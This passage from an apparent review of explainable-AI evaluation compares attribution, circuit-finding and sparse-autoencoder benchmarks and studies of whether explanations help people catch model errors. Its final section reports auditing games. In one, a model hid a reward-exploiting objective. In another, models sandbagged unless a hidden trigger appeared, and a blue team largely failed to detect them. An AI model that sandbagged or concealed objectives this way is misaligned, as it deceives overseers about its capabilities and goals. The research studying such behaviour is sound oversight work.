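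Extending such a comparison across architectures would be harder. Trees have no useful gradients, so Krishna's team could run only LIME and KernelSHAP on their tree-based models, which left just one of the 15 pairs of methods to compare. The factory's classifier would allow all 15 comparisons, but the result would depend on whether the features were pixels or larger regions. For the invoice agent, it isn't even clear what to explain. Sarpong and Commey call attribution for large language models largely an open problem, partly because the same input can lead to different outputs and partly because the sensible unit could be a word, a passage or a whole document.

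## Do benchmark scores carry over to other models and tasks

A program can also change a model's inputs and rerun it, so researchers can score many explanation methods on many models without asking people to judge the results. If the methods rank in the same order on every model and task, the factory's engineers can pick one from a published ranking. Otherwise, they have to repeat the comparison on their own classifier.

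A benchmark can rank explanation methods on a single model, or it can rank models using a single method. Suppose method A scores 0.9 on the bank's model and 0.6 on the factory's classifier, while method B scores 0.7 and 0.4. A beats B on both, so the ranking of methods carries over. Both methods also score higher on the bank's model, but this doesn't show that the bank's model is easier to explain, because the test may be easier with a dozen facts about an applicant than with a photograph.

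### Three automatic tests

A deletion test removes the inputs that an explanation ranks as most important and measures how far the output falls. If the explanation is faithful, the output should fall quickly. As with SHAP, researchers have to replace each removed input with something else.

Suppose a loan model scores applicants by adding up points. One applicant gets 5 points for income, 3 for savings and 1 for years in her job, for a total of 9. The average applicant gets 4, 1 and 1. Method A ranks her income as most important, then savings, then job. Method B ranks savings above income. The test follows each method's order, replacing her values one at a time with the average applicant's, and averages the three resulting scores. The method with the lower average is rated better.

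| Replacement | Method A's scores | Average | Method B's scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4, 1, 0 | 1.67 | 6, 1, 0 | 2.33 |
| Average applicant's value | 8, 6, 6 | 6.67 | 7, 6, 6 | 6.33 |

Method A scores higher when the test replaces features with zeros, and method B scores higher when it replaces them with averages. A correctly identifies income as the feature that gives this applicant the most points, while B correctly identifies savings as the feature that sets her apart from other people. With photographs, the replacement can also introduce a false signal. If the test blacks out part of a picture of undamaged metal, the classifier may mistake the black patch for a crack, even if those pixels had nothing to do with its original answer.

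Researchers can instead compare an explanation with a known answer. With synthetic data, they choose which inputs determine the correct label. But Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* that the model may not reach its decisions as the researchers intended. If only income determines the label but postcode tracks income closely, a network may learn to use postcode, and an explanation that correctly identifies postcode would lose points. Researchers can avoid this by constructing the model too, for example by training it to follow a known procedure. However, an explanation method that works on such a model may fail on one that learned its own procedure.

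The third kind of test changes a model's internals. If a feature in the invoice agent represents changed bank details, setting that feature to its value for a familiar account should make the agent treat a suspicious payment as routine. Here too, the result can depend on the replacement value.

### Faithfulness metrics that disagree

Before 2025, much of this work was about heat maps for image classifiers. In an example from Hedström and colleagues, the plain gradient ranks first of three methods under one faithfulness metric and last under another.

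Nobody knows the true explanation of a real network's output, so researchers can't check whether a metric measures faithfulness. The MetaQuantus framework instead checks whether the metric behaves reliably. Noise too slight to change the predicted class should leave a metric's scores and its ranking of explanation methods about the same, while noise strong enough to change the class should change the scores a lot. MetaQuantus combines the results into a number from 0 to 1, and none of the ten metrics tested came close to 1. On the ImageNet photographs, pixel flipping, which deletes the most important pixels first, got 0.70. Faithfulness correlation, which deletes random sets of pixels and compares the change in output with their attributions, got 0.48.

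These checks can expose a poor metric, but passing them doesn't show that a metric is right. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high would pass both, because its reading stays steady under small vibrations and changes when somebody else steps on.

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presented LATEC, a much larger benchmark that compared 17 methods using 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness. On photographs, a method that traces relevance through a transformer's attention layers ranked first on three of the faithfulness metrics and last on a fourth. For four other methods, only about 27% of cases showed significantly better agreement between the metrics than random rankings would.

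The rankings mostly carried over between datasets and architectures when the type of input stayed the same, with exceptions including methods that build heat maps from a network's last convolutional layer. Rankings often changed between types of input. LIME's median rank for faithfulness was 16th of 17 on photographs but 6th of 14 on point clouds, which represent three-dimensional shapes as sets of points. The factory could learn something from results on other photographs, but much less from results on three-dimensional scans. Even a ranking that carries over may be an average of metrics that disagree in the same way every time, in which case the factory still wouldn't know which metric to believe.

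LATEC ranks explanation methods rather than models. Klein and colleagues used ranks because the raw scores mean nothing on their own, and they say the benchmark doesn't show how faithful any method is in absolute terms. They also left out language models, which need different methods and metrics, but three benchmarks filled much of that gap in 2025.

### Finding circuits and concepts in language models

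*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has two tracks. The first scores methods for finding circuits, which are sets of a network's parts and connections that carry out a particular task. The tasks include completing a sentence with the right person's name, doing arithmetic and answering multiple-choice science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

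To test a circuit, a program keeps its activations and replaces the others with activations from a paired input, which often has a different correct answer. If m is how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the other one, the circuit's faithfulness is

f = [m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)] / [m(whole model) − m(empty circuit)]

For example, if m is 4 for the whole model, −4 when the program replaces everything, and 2 for the circuit, then f = (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. MIB calculates f for circuits of ten sizes. One score is the average distance between f and 1, so 0 is best. A second is the average of f, so higher is better. A circuit with f = 1.2, which favors the right answer more strongly than the whole model does, therefore improves the second score but worsens the first. Mueller and colleagues recommend the first for explaining everything a model does on a task, including its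 mistakes, and the second for finding the parts that help it.

The table gives the first score for some of the methods. Edge attribution uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. Two variants average the gradients over several steps, one varying the inputs and the other varying the activations. Information flow routes compare activations without changing any. The last column comes from a network that the team trained to contain a known circuit. It measures how well each method separates the circuit's connections from the rest, so higher is better.

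| Method | GPT-2, names | Llama, names | Llama, easy science | Llama, hard science | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Averaged over inputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Averaged over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

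Edge attribution averaged over inputs had the highest mean score across all the models and tasks. The broad ranking carried over, since all three versions of edge attribution beat random circuits in every case, but the best version varied. On the hard science questions, the simplest version scored highest.

The methods rank differently on the known circuit. Information flow routes did worse than random circuits on Llama's names task but tied with the overall leader on the known circuit. Exact activation patching, which measures each connection's effect directly instead of estimating it, had the best score on GPT-2 (0.02) but did worse than random on the known circuit (0.28). Mueller and colleagues suggest that its score may be worse because the method is so slow that they used fewer examples. One constructed network is weak evidence, but it shows that a method can do well on one kind of automatic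 test and badly on another.

The replacement value also matters here. When Mueller and colleagues ran edge attribution with average activations instead of those from the paired input, its GPT-2 score worsened from 0.03 to 0.29. They expected this because the final test also uses the paired inputs. On the known circuit, average activations did slightly better, 0.78 to 0.73. Some of the paired inputs' advantage on the main test may therefore come from using them in both the search and the scoring.

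MIB's second track scores methods for locating concepts in a model. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one, and a researcher thinks they have found where it stores the carried digit. To test this, the researcher can replace that part of the activations with the same part from a run on 30 + 47, which needs no carrying. If the location is right, the answer should change from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search, which learns directions that fit the researcher's hypothesis about the model, did best overall. This isn't surprising, because it was the only method that used the hypothesis to construct its features. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

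Even this ranking depends on whether scores are averaged across layers or taken from each method's best layer. For the answer to easy science questions in Gemma-2, alignment search averaged 88% accuracy, while copying the whole activation vector averaged 63%. At each method's best layer, copying the whole vector reached 100% and alignment search reached 94%. No method clearly found the carried digit in Gemma-2, and the methods found only faint signs of it in Llama.

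*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes later entries to MIB. For finding circuits, it worked well to combine several methods or to filter out parts whose effect was unstable. Non-linear methods substantially improved results for locating concepts. Because later entries can change the ranking, any ranking from MIB needs a date as well as a model and a task.

MIB also can't rank the four models by how explainable they are. Mueller and colleagues note that the best and worst possible circuit scores are hard to know for a realistic network. The difference between a score of 0.03 on GPT-2 and 0.22 on Llama could be due to the models, the tasks or the range of scores possible for each.

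### Comparing sparse autoencoders

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 sparse autoencoders of seven kinds and compared them on eight metrics. Most of the results are for Gemma-2-2B, with some for the much smaller Pythia-160M.

One metric, loss recovered, measures how well the language model still predicts text when the autoencoder's copy of its activations replaces the real ones. Suppose the model's prediction error is normally 2.0, rises to 2.4 with the copy, and rises to 10 with the activations set to zero. The autoencoder then recovers (10 − 2.4)/(10 − 2.0) = 95% of the loss. If the comparison instead used a milder replacement that raised the error only to 4, the same autoencoder would recover 80%.

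Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity, although they were slightly worse at reconstruction. They were especially good at separating concepts. One test of this uses a classifier that has learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender, and researchers try to remove the gender information by switching off a few features. Matryoshka's advantage on this test didn't appear in Pythia-160M, a small model. Karvonen and colleagues think the model represents such concepts too weakly, and they question whether the metrics work the same way at different scales.

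Larger autoencoders reconstructed activations better and had features that were easier to describe, but most kinds became worse at separating concepts as they grew. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the metrics can't meaningfully be combined into one score, for much the same reason that the levels in a profile can't simply be added up.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, compares sparse autoencoders with quite different techniques, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and 500 concepts per layer. One task is to detect whether a text contains a concept, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The other is steering, or making the model bring the concept into its answers. A language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic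 mean of the three, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns both tasks together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The ranking of methods carried over fairly well between the two models but poorly between the two tasks. The linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, practically tied for first at detection but ranked 11th of 12 methods at steering. Prompting was best at steering in three of the four settings and scored only 0.003 below fine-tuning in the other. ReFT-r1 was best at detection in three settings but third on average, because it did much worse at the later layer of the larger model.

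Results for the autoencoders depended heavily on which feature stood for each concept. When Wu and colleagues used labeled examples to choose the feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, almost as good as prompting, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. So the feature that best detects a concept may not be the best one for producing it.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebutted AxBench. They matched autoencoder features to the tags that people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. Their autoencoders steered almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, but not as well as prompting. However, they kept only the 50 best matches among features that seemed likely to affect the output. Their result shows how well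 the best features can steer, whereas AxBench sampled concepts, including some for which the autoencoder may have had no good feature.

AxBench doesn't rank models either. Prompting scored about 1.07 on the larger Gemma model and 0.71 on the smaller one, probably because the larger model follows instructions better, not because it is easier to explain.

### High scores for untrained networks

SAEBench includes a widely used test of how easy features are to describe. A language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description, then uses the description to predict which new texts activate the feature. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score as the share of correct predictions. The test is similar to asking people which images activate a unit in a vision model.

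In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether automated interpretability scores show that a network has learned anything. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made versions with random weights, which can't predict text. They trained sparse autoencoders on both and scored 100 features from each. In many settings, the trained and random networks had similar scores. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and scores fell almost to chance.

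A random network can still pass on information about which word it received. A feature that is active only on the word "bank" is easy to describe, but the description reveals nothing that the network learned. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over tokens. A feature that is active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one spread equally over eight tokens has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, which suggests more abstract features. In random models, it was usually lower and did not rise like this. But entropy can't replace the score, since the noise control had high entropy too.

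The result covers only one family of models, and the gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models. An earlier study of single-layer transformers found that the scores did separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues allow that autoencoders may find something extra in trained models, but argue that a high average score isn't enough to show it.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check with random parts in the autoencoder instead of the language model. Their partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for ease of description, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. Scores were also close for detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and for editing facts, such as changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language as French (0.73 against 0.72).

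These near-ties are less damaging than they sound, because most come from autoencoders whose features start in random directions but can move during training, as long as their cosine similarity to the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) A feature at that limit can have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its starting one. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so the features still have plenty of room to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the share of variation reconstructed fell from 85% to 58%, and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.60. The detection score barely changed, so it does seem to be no use for distinguishing learned features from random ones.

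They also tested the autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder, including Matryoshka, accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Matryoshka's lead in SAEBench didn't carry over to this test. The artificial features were independent of each other, unlike most real concepts, so the ranking could change again with more realistic data.

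### Ranking models with one method

Some researchers use the automated score to rank models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests an architecture in which only a few neurons are active at a time. With 100 neurons sampled from each model, the sparse model scored 0.866 and a small ordinary model scored 0.565, barely above chance. An ordinary model that predicted text as well as the sparse one scored 0.605, and one with the same width as the sparse model scored 0.667. These comparisons are good evidence that sparsity made the neurons easier to describe, rather than worse performance or a larger number of neurons. Scoring randomized versions of each model would also be useful, given Heap and colleagues' result.

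But the ranking applies to neurons, and someone studying an ordinary model might use a sparse autoencoder instead. Korznikov and colleagues' normal autoencoders scored 0.90 on one such model, Gemma-2-2B. The two figures come from different models and slightly different tests, so they don't show that Gemma is easier to understand. They do suggest that an ordinary model can look much more or less explainable depending on whether researchers score its neurons or the features an autoencoder learns from it.

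Comparing different architectures would raise the same problem. A bank could train a decision tree and a neural network on the same applications, explain both with SHAP, and run the same deletion test with the same replacement values. The scores would measure how well SHAP explains each model. The tree might score lower and still be easier to understand, because a loan officer can read its twelve questions without SHAP. A deletion score would be even less useful for judging oversight of the invoice agent. AuditBench, a set of language models with planted misbehavior, tests more directly whether a tool helps an investigator find that misbehavior.

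## Do explanations help people notice a model's mistakes

A loan officer who sees an explanation for each decision may feel better informed, and she may make better use of the model when it is right. Neither means that she will notice when it is wrong, which is what oversight requires. Researchers often merge these outcomes, partly because overall accuracy combines the last two. If a model is right in a share p of cases, and people decide correctly in a share a of those cases and a share r of the others, then

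accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r

Suppose the bank's model is right 90% of the time, and an explanation raises a from 0.80 to 0.90 but lowers r from 0.50 to 0.30. Overall accuracy rises from 0.77 to 0.84, even though the officer catches fewer of the model's errors. Some experiments can't detect such a drop. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so there were no errors to catch.

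### Seeing inside a simple model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people correct it, in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some could see how much weight the model gave each fact, while others saw only its predictions.

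People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions. But the test included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its estimate by $700,000. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated estimate than people who couldn't.

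The harm disappeared in the third experiment, in which people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, except among people who were also warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. The experiments tested only members of the public, on one task with one kind of model. Experts may get more from a visible model, as the researchers did when they used the weights to work out which apartments it would get wrong.

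### Heat maps and shortcuts

A model has learned a shortcut if it relies on something that correlates with the right answer in its training data but has no real connection to it, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Heat maps seem well suited to exposing shortcuts because they can show that the model is relying on the tag.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling models that classify dogs. One model had learned to rely on the background of the photographs, and the heat maps showed this. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With two of the three kinds of heat map, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for the faulty one. With the third, it was 3 for both. People rejected models with some other faults more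 firmly, but mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong.

The follow-up, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, had 200 participants and added a group that saw no explanations. The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts and told the others nothing. These are the median ratings:

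| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo's team concluded that none of the explanation methods worked without a warning, because people did not clearly reject the faulty model. That is a fair reading of a median rating of 3, but the explanations did help somewhat. Without a warning, people who saw heat maps or concept scores rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one, while people who saw no explanation rated both the same.

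Only participants who were warned and saw concept scores gave the faulty model a median rating below 3. These scores measure how much a model depends on a concept someone has chosen to test, so they help most when people already suspect the problem. In separate tests without participants, heat maps also gave false alarms, often highlighting a hospital tag even when the model ignored it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. But its score evaluates the explanation methods, not the people using them, who can overlook information that an explanation contains.

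Explanations seem not to have helped clinicians notice a biased model's mistakes in a randomized experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the experiment, which gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked about three possible causes. The clinicians saw predictions from a normal model for some patients and from a deliberately biased one for others. About half of them also saw heat maps as explanations.

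Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The normal model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heat maps. Some heat maps clearly showed the bias, for example by highlighting low bone density in patients over 80, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

The heat maps' benefit with the biased model, 2.3 points before rounding, was not statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so heat maps might have offset more than half of the harm. The experiment gives good evidence that they didn't offset all of it, and weaker evidence that they had no effect.

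The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not significant. These figures are for overall accuracy, so they don't show whether the surgeons caught more of the AI's errors.

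Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, think such problems call for better explanations and better training. They point out that many researchers also misuse p-values, and argue that this is not a good reason to abandon significance tests. They also think images are an especially hard case. When a heat map highlights a kidney, a doctor can't tell whether the model recognized a kidney there or something else, but when an explanation of a prediction from health records singles out a patient's glucose level, the doctor knows what that means. This is plausible, but the apartment experiments also used facts that anybody could understand, and people still missed the error.

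### Being satisfied with an explanation

Many researchers evaluate explanations with questionnaires, which are much cheaper than experiments on real decisions. On the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, for example, users rate whether an explanation is understandable and meets their needs. A questionnaire can be a valid measure of satisfaction without predicting whether people will catch a model's errors.

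In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared questionnaires and a prediction test with performance on a real decision. In the prediction test, 183 people guessed what a simulated AI would decide about the fat content of a plate of food. In the decision task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most with the AI's help. One type of explanation showed similar plates, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognized.

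| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses about the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people guessing about the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people making the decision | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Explanations raised accuracy overall, from 68% to 74%. But people who made the decision preferred and trusted the type of explanation with which they caught fewer errors. The prediction test didn't distinguish between the two types, although the people who took it happened to prefer the one with which decision-makers caught more errors.

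With a more accurate AI, overall accuracy could also have favored the wrong explanation. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time. If it had been right more than about 83% of the time and people's rates had stayed the same, ingredient lists would have given higher overall accuracy, because their 3-point advantage on the AI's correct answers would have outweighed their 15-point disadvantage on its errors. The 3-point difference was not significant, so the 83% figure is unreliable, but a company that compared only overall accuracy could easily choose the explanation with which people miss more errors.

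Explanations that are easy to understand can also lead people to conclude too much. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people four types of explanation for models that predict disease. For each type, participants judged one statement that the explanation could settle and one that it couldn't. A chart might show, for example, that glucose matters most to the model overall. Many people wrongly thought such a chart also showed whether higher values raise the predicted risk.

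People understood what the charts showed fairly well, with 85% correct for a map of the model's decisions and 68% for a chart of feature importance. They got only 53% correct for explanations of what would change the result, but were better at recognizing what these explanations left out. Those who read too much into an explanation were more confident than those who saw its limits. In the main analysis, neither chart misled people significantly more than a display of the model itself, so the pattern is less general than the paper's title suggests. The study didn't test whether anyone noticed a wrong prediction.

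### Explanations from language models

Older explanation methods produce numbers and heat maps, whereas language models can argue for their answers in fluent prose. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which AI explanations made people agree with a model more often, whether or not it was right. Making people think before they see the AI's answer, among other measures, has reduced over-reliance (accepting a model's wrong answers) without making people better at judging when to rely on the AI.

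Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, split 125 high school graduates into five groups of 25 and gave them science and math problems that most couldn't solve. Each person saw eight answers from a language model, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | Rated helpful |
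|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | – |
| An argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 72.4% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 64.0% |
| The full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 56.5% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments both for and against an answer improve their judgment. Their figures support this only in part. The full chain of thought led people to accept many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so it improved their judgment too. Arguments for and against reduced over-reliance the most, but with about 100 wrong answers per group, the 7-point drop is only about one standard error.

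Participants in every group oversaw the model poorly. They would score 0.28 on g-mean², OpenAI's monitoring metric, with no explanation and 0.36 with arguments for and against. A coin toss would score 0.25.

The clearest evidence that explanations help people catch errors comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people logic questions from the US law school admission test, with answers from an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5% of its errors and agreed with 62.5% of its right answers. With an explanation written by the AI, they corrected 47.5% of its errors and agreed with 89.2% of its right answers. Explanations by human experts helped less, with 36.2% of errors corrected and 68.3% agreement with right answers.

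Each group had only 20 people, who together had 80 chances to correct an error. If those chances were independent, the 20-point gain would be about 2.7 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence. But the paper gives exactly the same test statistic for error correction as for overall accuracy. One of the two may be a copying mistake, so the result needs to be replicated.

The benefit did not carry over to visual puzzles, in which people find the missing panel in a pattern. In one experiment, 100 people were split into five groups, and those who saw AI-written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group with AI help. People who saw the AI's probability for each option corrected 37.5%. The differences between groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). In a smaller experiment with similar puzzles, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy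 from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation then raised people's confidence but not their accuracy.

One possible reason for the difference is that people can check an argument about a short text against the text itself, while a description of a visual pattern may be harder to check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* cites Fok and Weld's similar argument that explanations rarely improve joint decisions because they don't help people verify the answer. Palod's team also describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones.

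People also miss errors in the reasoning itself. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 people each read one chain of thought leading to a moral judgment about a pictured situation, and most of the chains contained errors the team had inserted. Readers noticed 69.0% of contradictions and 66.3% of invented details, but only 39.4% of missing steps. When the reasoning was sound, 15.5% still reported an error. A confident tone reduced the odds of noticing an error by about 39% compared with a neutral one.

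Missing steps were also the most common error in the reasoning that six models produced on their own. That is a bad combination for anyone supervising the invoice agent, whose chain of thought might leave out a change to a supplier's account. Park and colleagues also found that people who trusted the model more detected fewer errors. But finding an error gives people good reason to trust the model less, so this doesn't show that trust made them careless.

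Training people may help. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught users which kinds of questions a language model often gets wrong. The users got better at anticipating its errors, but this benefit didn't appear in the joint accuracy of users and model.

### Which grades predicted error detection

These experiments varied several features that raise a system's explainability grade on a chart or standard, and none of those features reliably predicted how many errors people caught. None of the experiments tested whether the grades themselves predicted this.

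A linear model with visible weights would rank near the top of most charts of explainability, yet seeing the weights either made no difference or made people worse at correcting a large error. The weights were perfectly faithful to the model, so a high faithfulness score wouldn't have predicted better error detection. A score for how well people can predict the model wouldn't have either, because the version that was easiest to predict was among those whose users did worse.

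The levels in a written standard may be too coarse to distinguish explanations that help people notice mistakes from those that help less. Level 3 for users in IEEE 7001 requires an answer to "why did you just do that?" An argument for the model's answer could meet that requirement, and so could a set of arguments for and against it. In Palod's experiment, people accepted 58.0% of wrong answers when they saw only an argument for the answer, and 46.9% when they saw arguments for and against it.

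Satisfaction ratings only sometimes match how well explanations work. In Buçinca's real decision task, people rated the worse explanation higher, and in Palod's experiment, the explanation people most often called helpful was associated with the most over-reliance. But on Cohen's logic questions, people's ratings of their own understanding ranked the three types of added help in the same order as the share of errors corrected. Ratings like those from Herm's medical students therefore may or may not show which explanations help people notice a model's mistakes.

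The most promising measure is error verifiability, which *Justified or Just Convincing?* defines as how well a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. It measures the outcome directly, not something that might predict it. But Cohen's results suggest that the same type of explanation could score high on logic questions and low on visual puzzles.

### An experiment to test a grade

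To test whether a grade predicts error detection, researchers could take five systems, including a decision tree, an image classifier and a language model agent, and prepare four explanations for each. Graders would score all 20 combinations in advance. Other people would then make decisions using one combination each, while five more groups, one per system, would see only the system's answers. For each combination, the researchers would calculate how many more errors people caught, and how many more right answers they rejected, than the group that saw only that system's answers. They could then check whether combinations with higher grades brought larger gains.

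The groups would have to be much larger than those in the recent studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from r₁ to r₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₂ − r₁)²

independent chances to catch an error. For a rise from 30% to 40%, n is 353. If each person sees four errors, and one person's results are correlated at 0.2, this takes about 142 people per group, compared with 20 in Cohen's experiments and 25 in Palod's. The 25 groups would need about 3,550 people, slightly fewer than took part in the apartment experiments. With 20 combinations, a correlation between grade and gain would have to be at least 0.44 to count as significant.

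The researchers should also repeat the experiment with an AI that is rarely wrong. The AI was wrong 25% of the time in Buçinca's experiments, 40% in two of Cohen's and 50% in Palod's. People who encounter an error every few minutes may stay more alert than a loan officer who encounters one a month.

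## Do interpretability tools help auditors find planted misbehavior

Loan officers check a model's decisions one at a time, while auditors look for misbehavior in the model as a whole, preferably before anyone uses it. If a company audited its invoice agent and found nothing, nobody could tell whether there was no misbehavior to find or the auditors had missed it.

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to misbehave in a particular way, for example to approve any payment to a certain supplier, and a separate group of investigators has to find out what is wrong with it. The researchers know the answer, so they can count how often the investigators are right. If some investigators get an interpretability tool and others only a chat window, the difference in their success shows how much the tool helps.

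### Human investigators

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game in which four teams looked for a language model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). That is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to show which tools made the difference. The game also included no harmless models, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

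*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include harmless models. A red team prepared five language models. Two deliberately underperformed on tests unless the prompt contained a hidden signal, which could lead a developer to think they were too weak to be dangerous. The other three were harmless but designed to attract suspicion. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to investigate, then another 80 with permission to train the models.

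| Model | What it did | Blue team's estimate that it underperformed on purpose | Estimate after training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". This excluded Yew, which was a copy of the small, harmless model the team had been given for comparison, disguised to look larger. The team was right about only one of the five models, Oak, and even then it was most confident about the wrong test. It put the chance of deliberate underperformance at 92% on a set of reasoning problems where Oak was doing its best, and at 75% on the hacking challenges. These estimates may overstate what the team believed, because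 the rules rewarded confident answers. With training access, the team got two of the five models right, fewer than the 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

The blue team relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Its white-box tool, a set of linear probes trained to tell honest statements from dishonest ones, would have served it better. The probes correctly gave high readings for Cedar on many tests. But they also reacted to harmless habits of phrasing in Baobab and Oak, so the team didn't trust them enough to use the Cedar readings in its audit.

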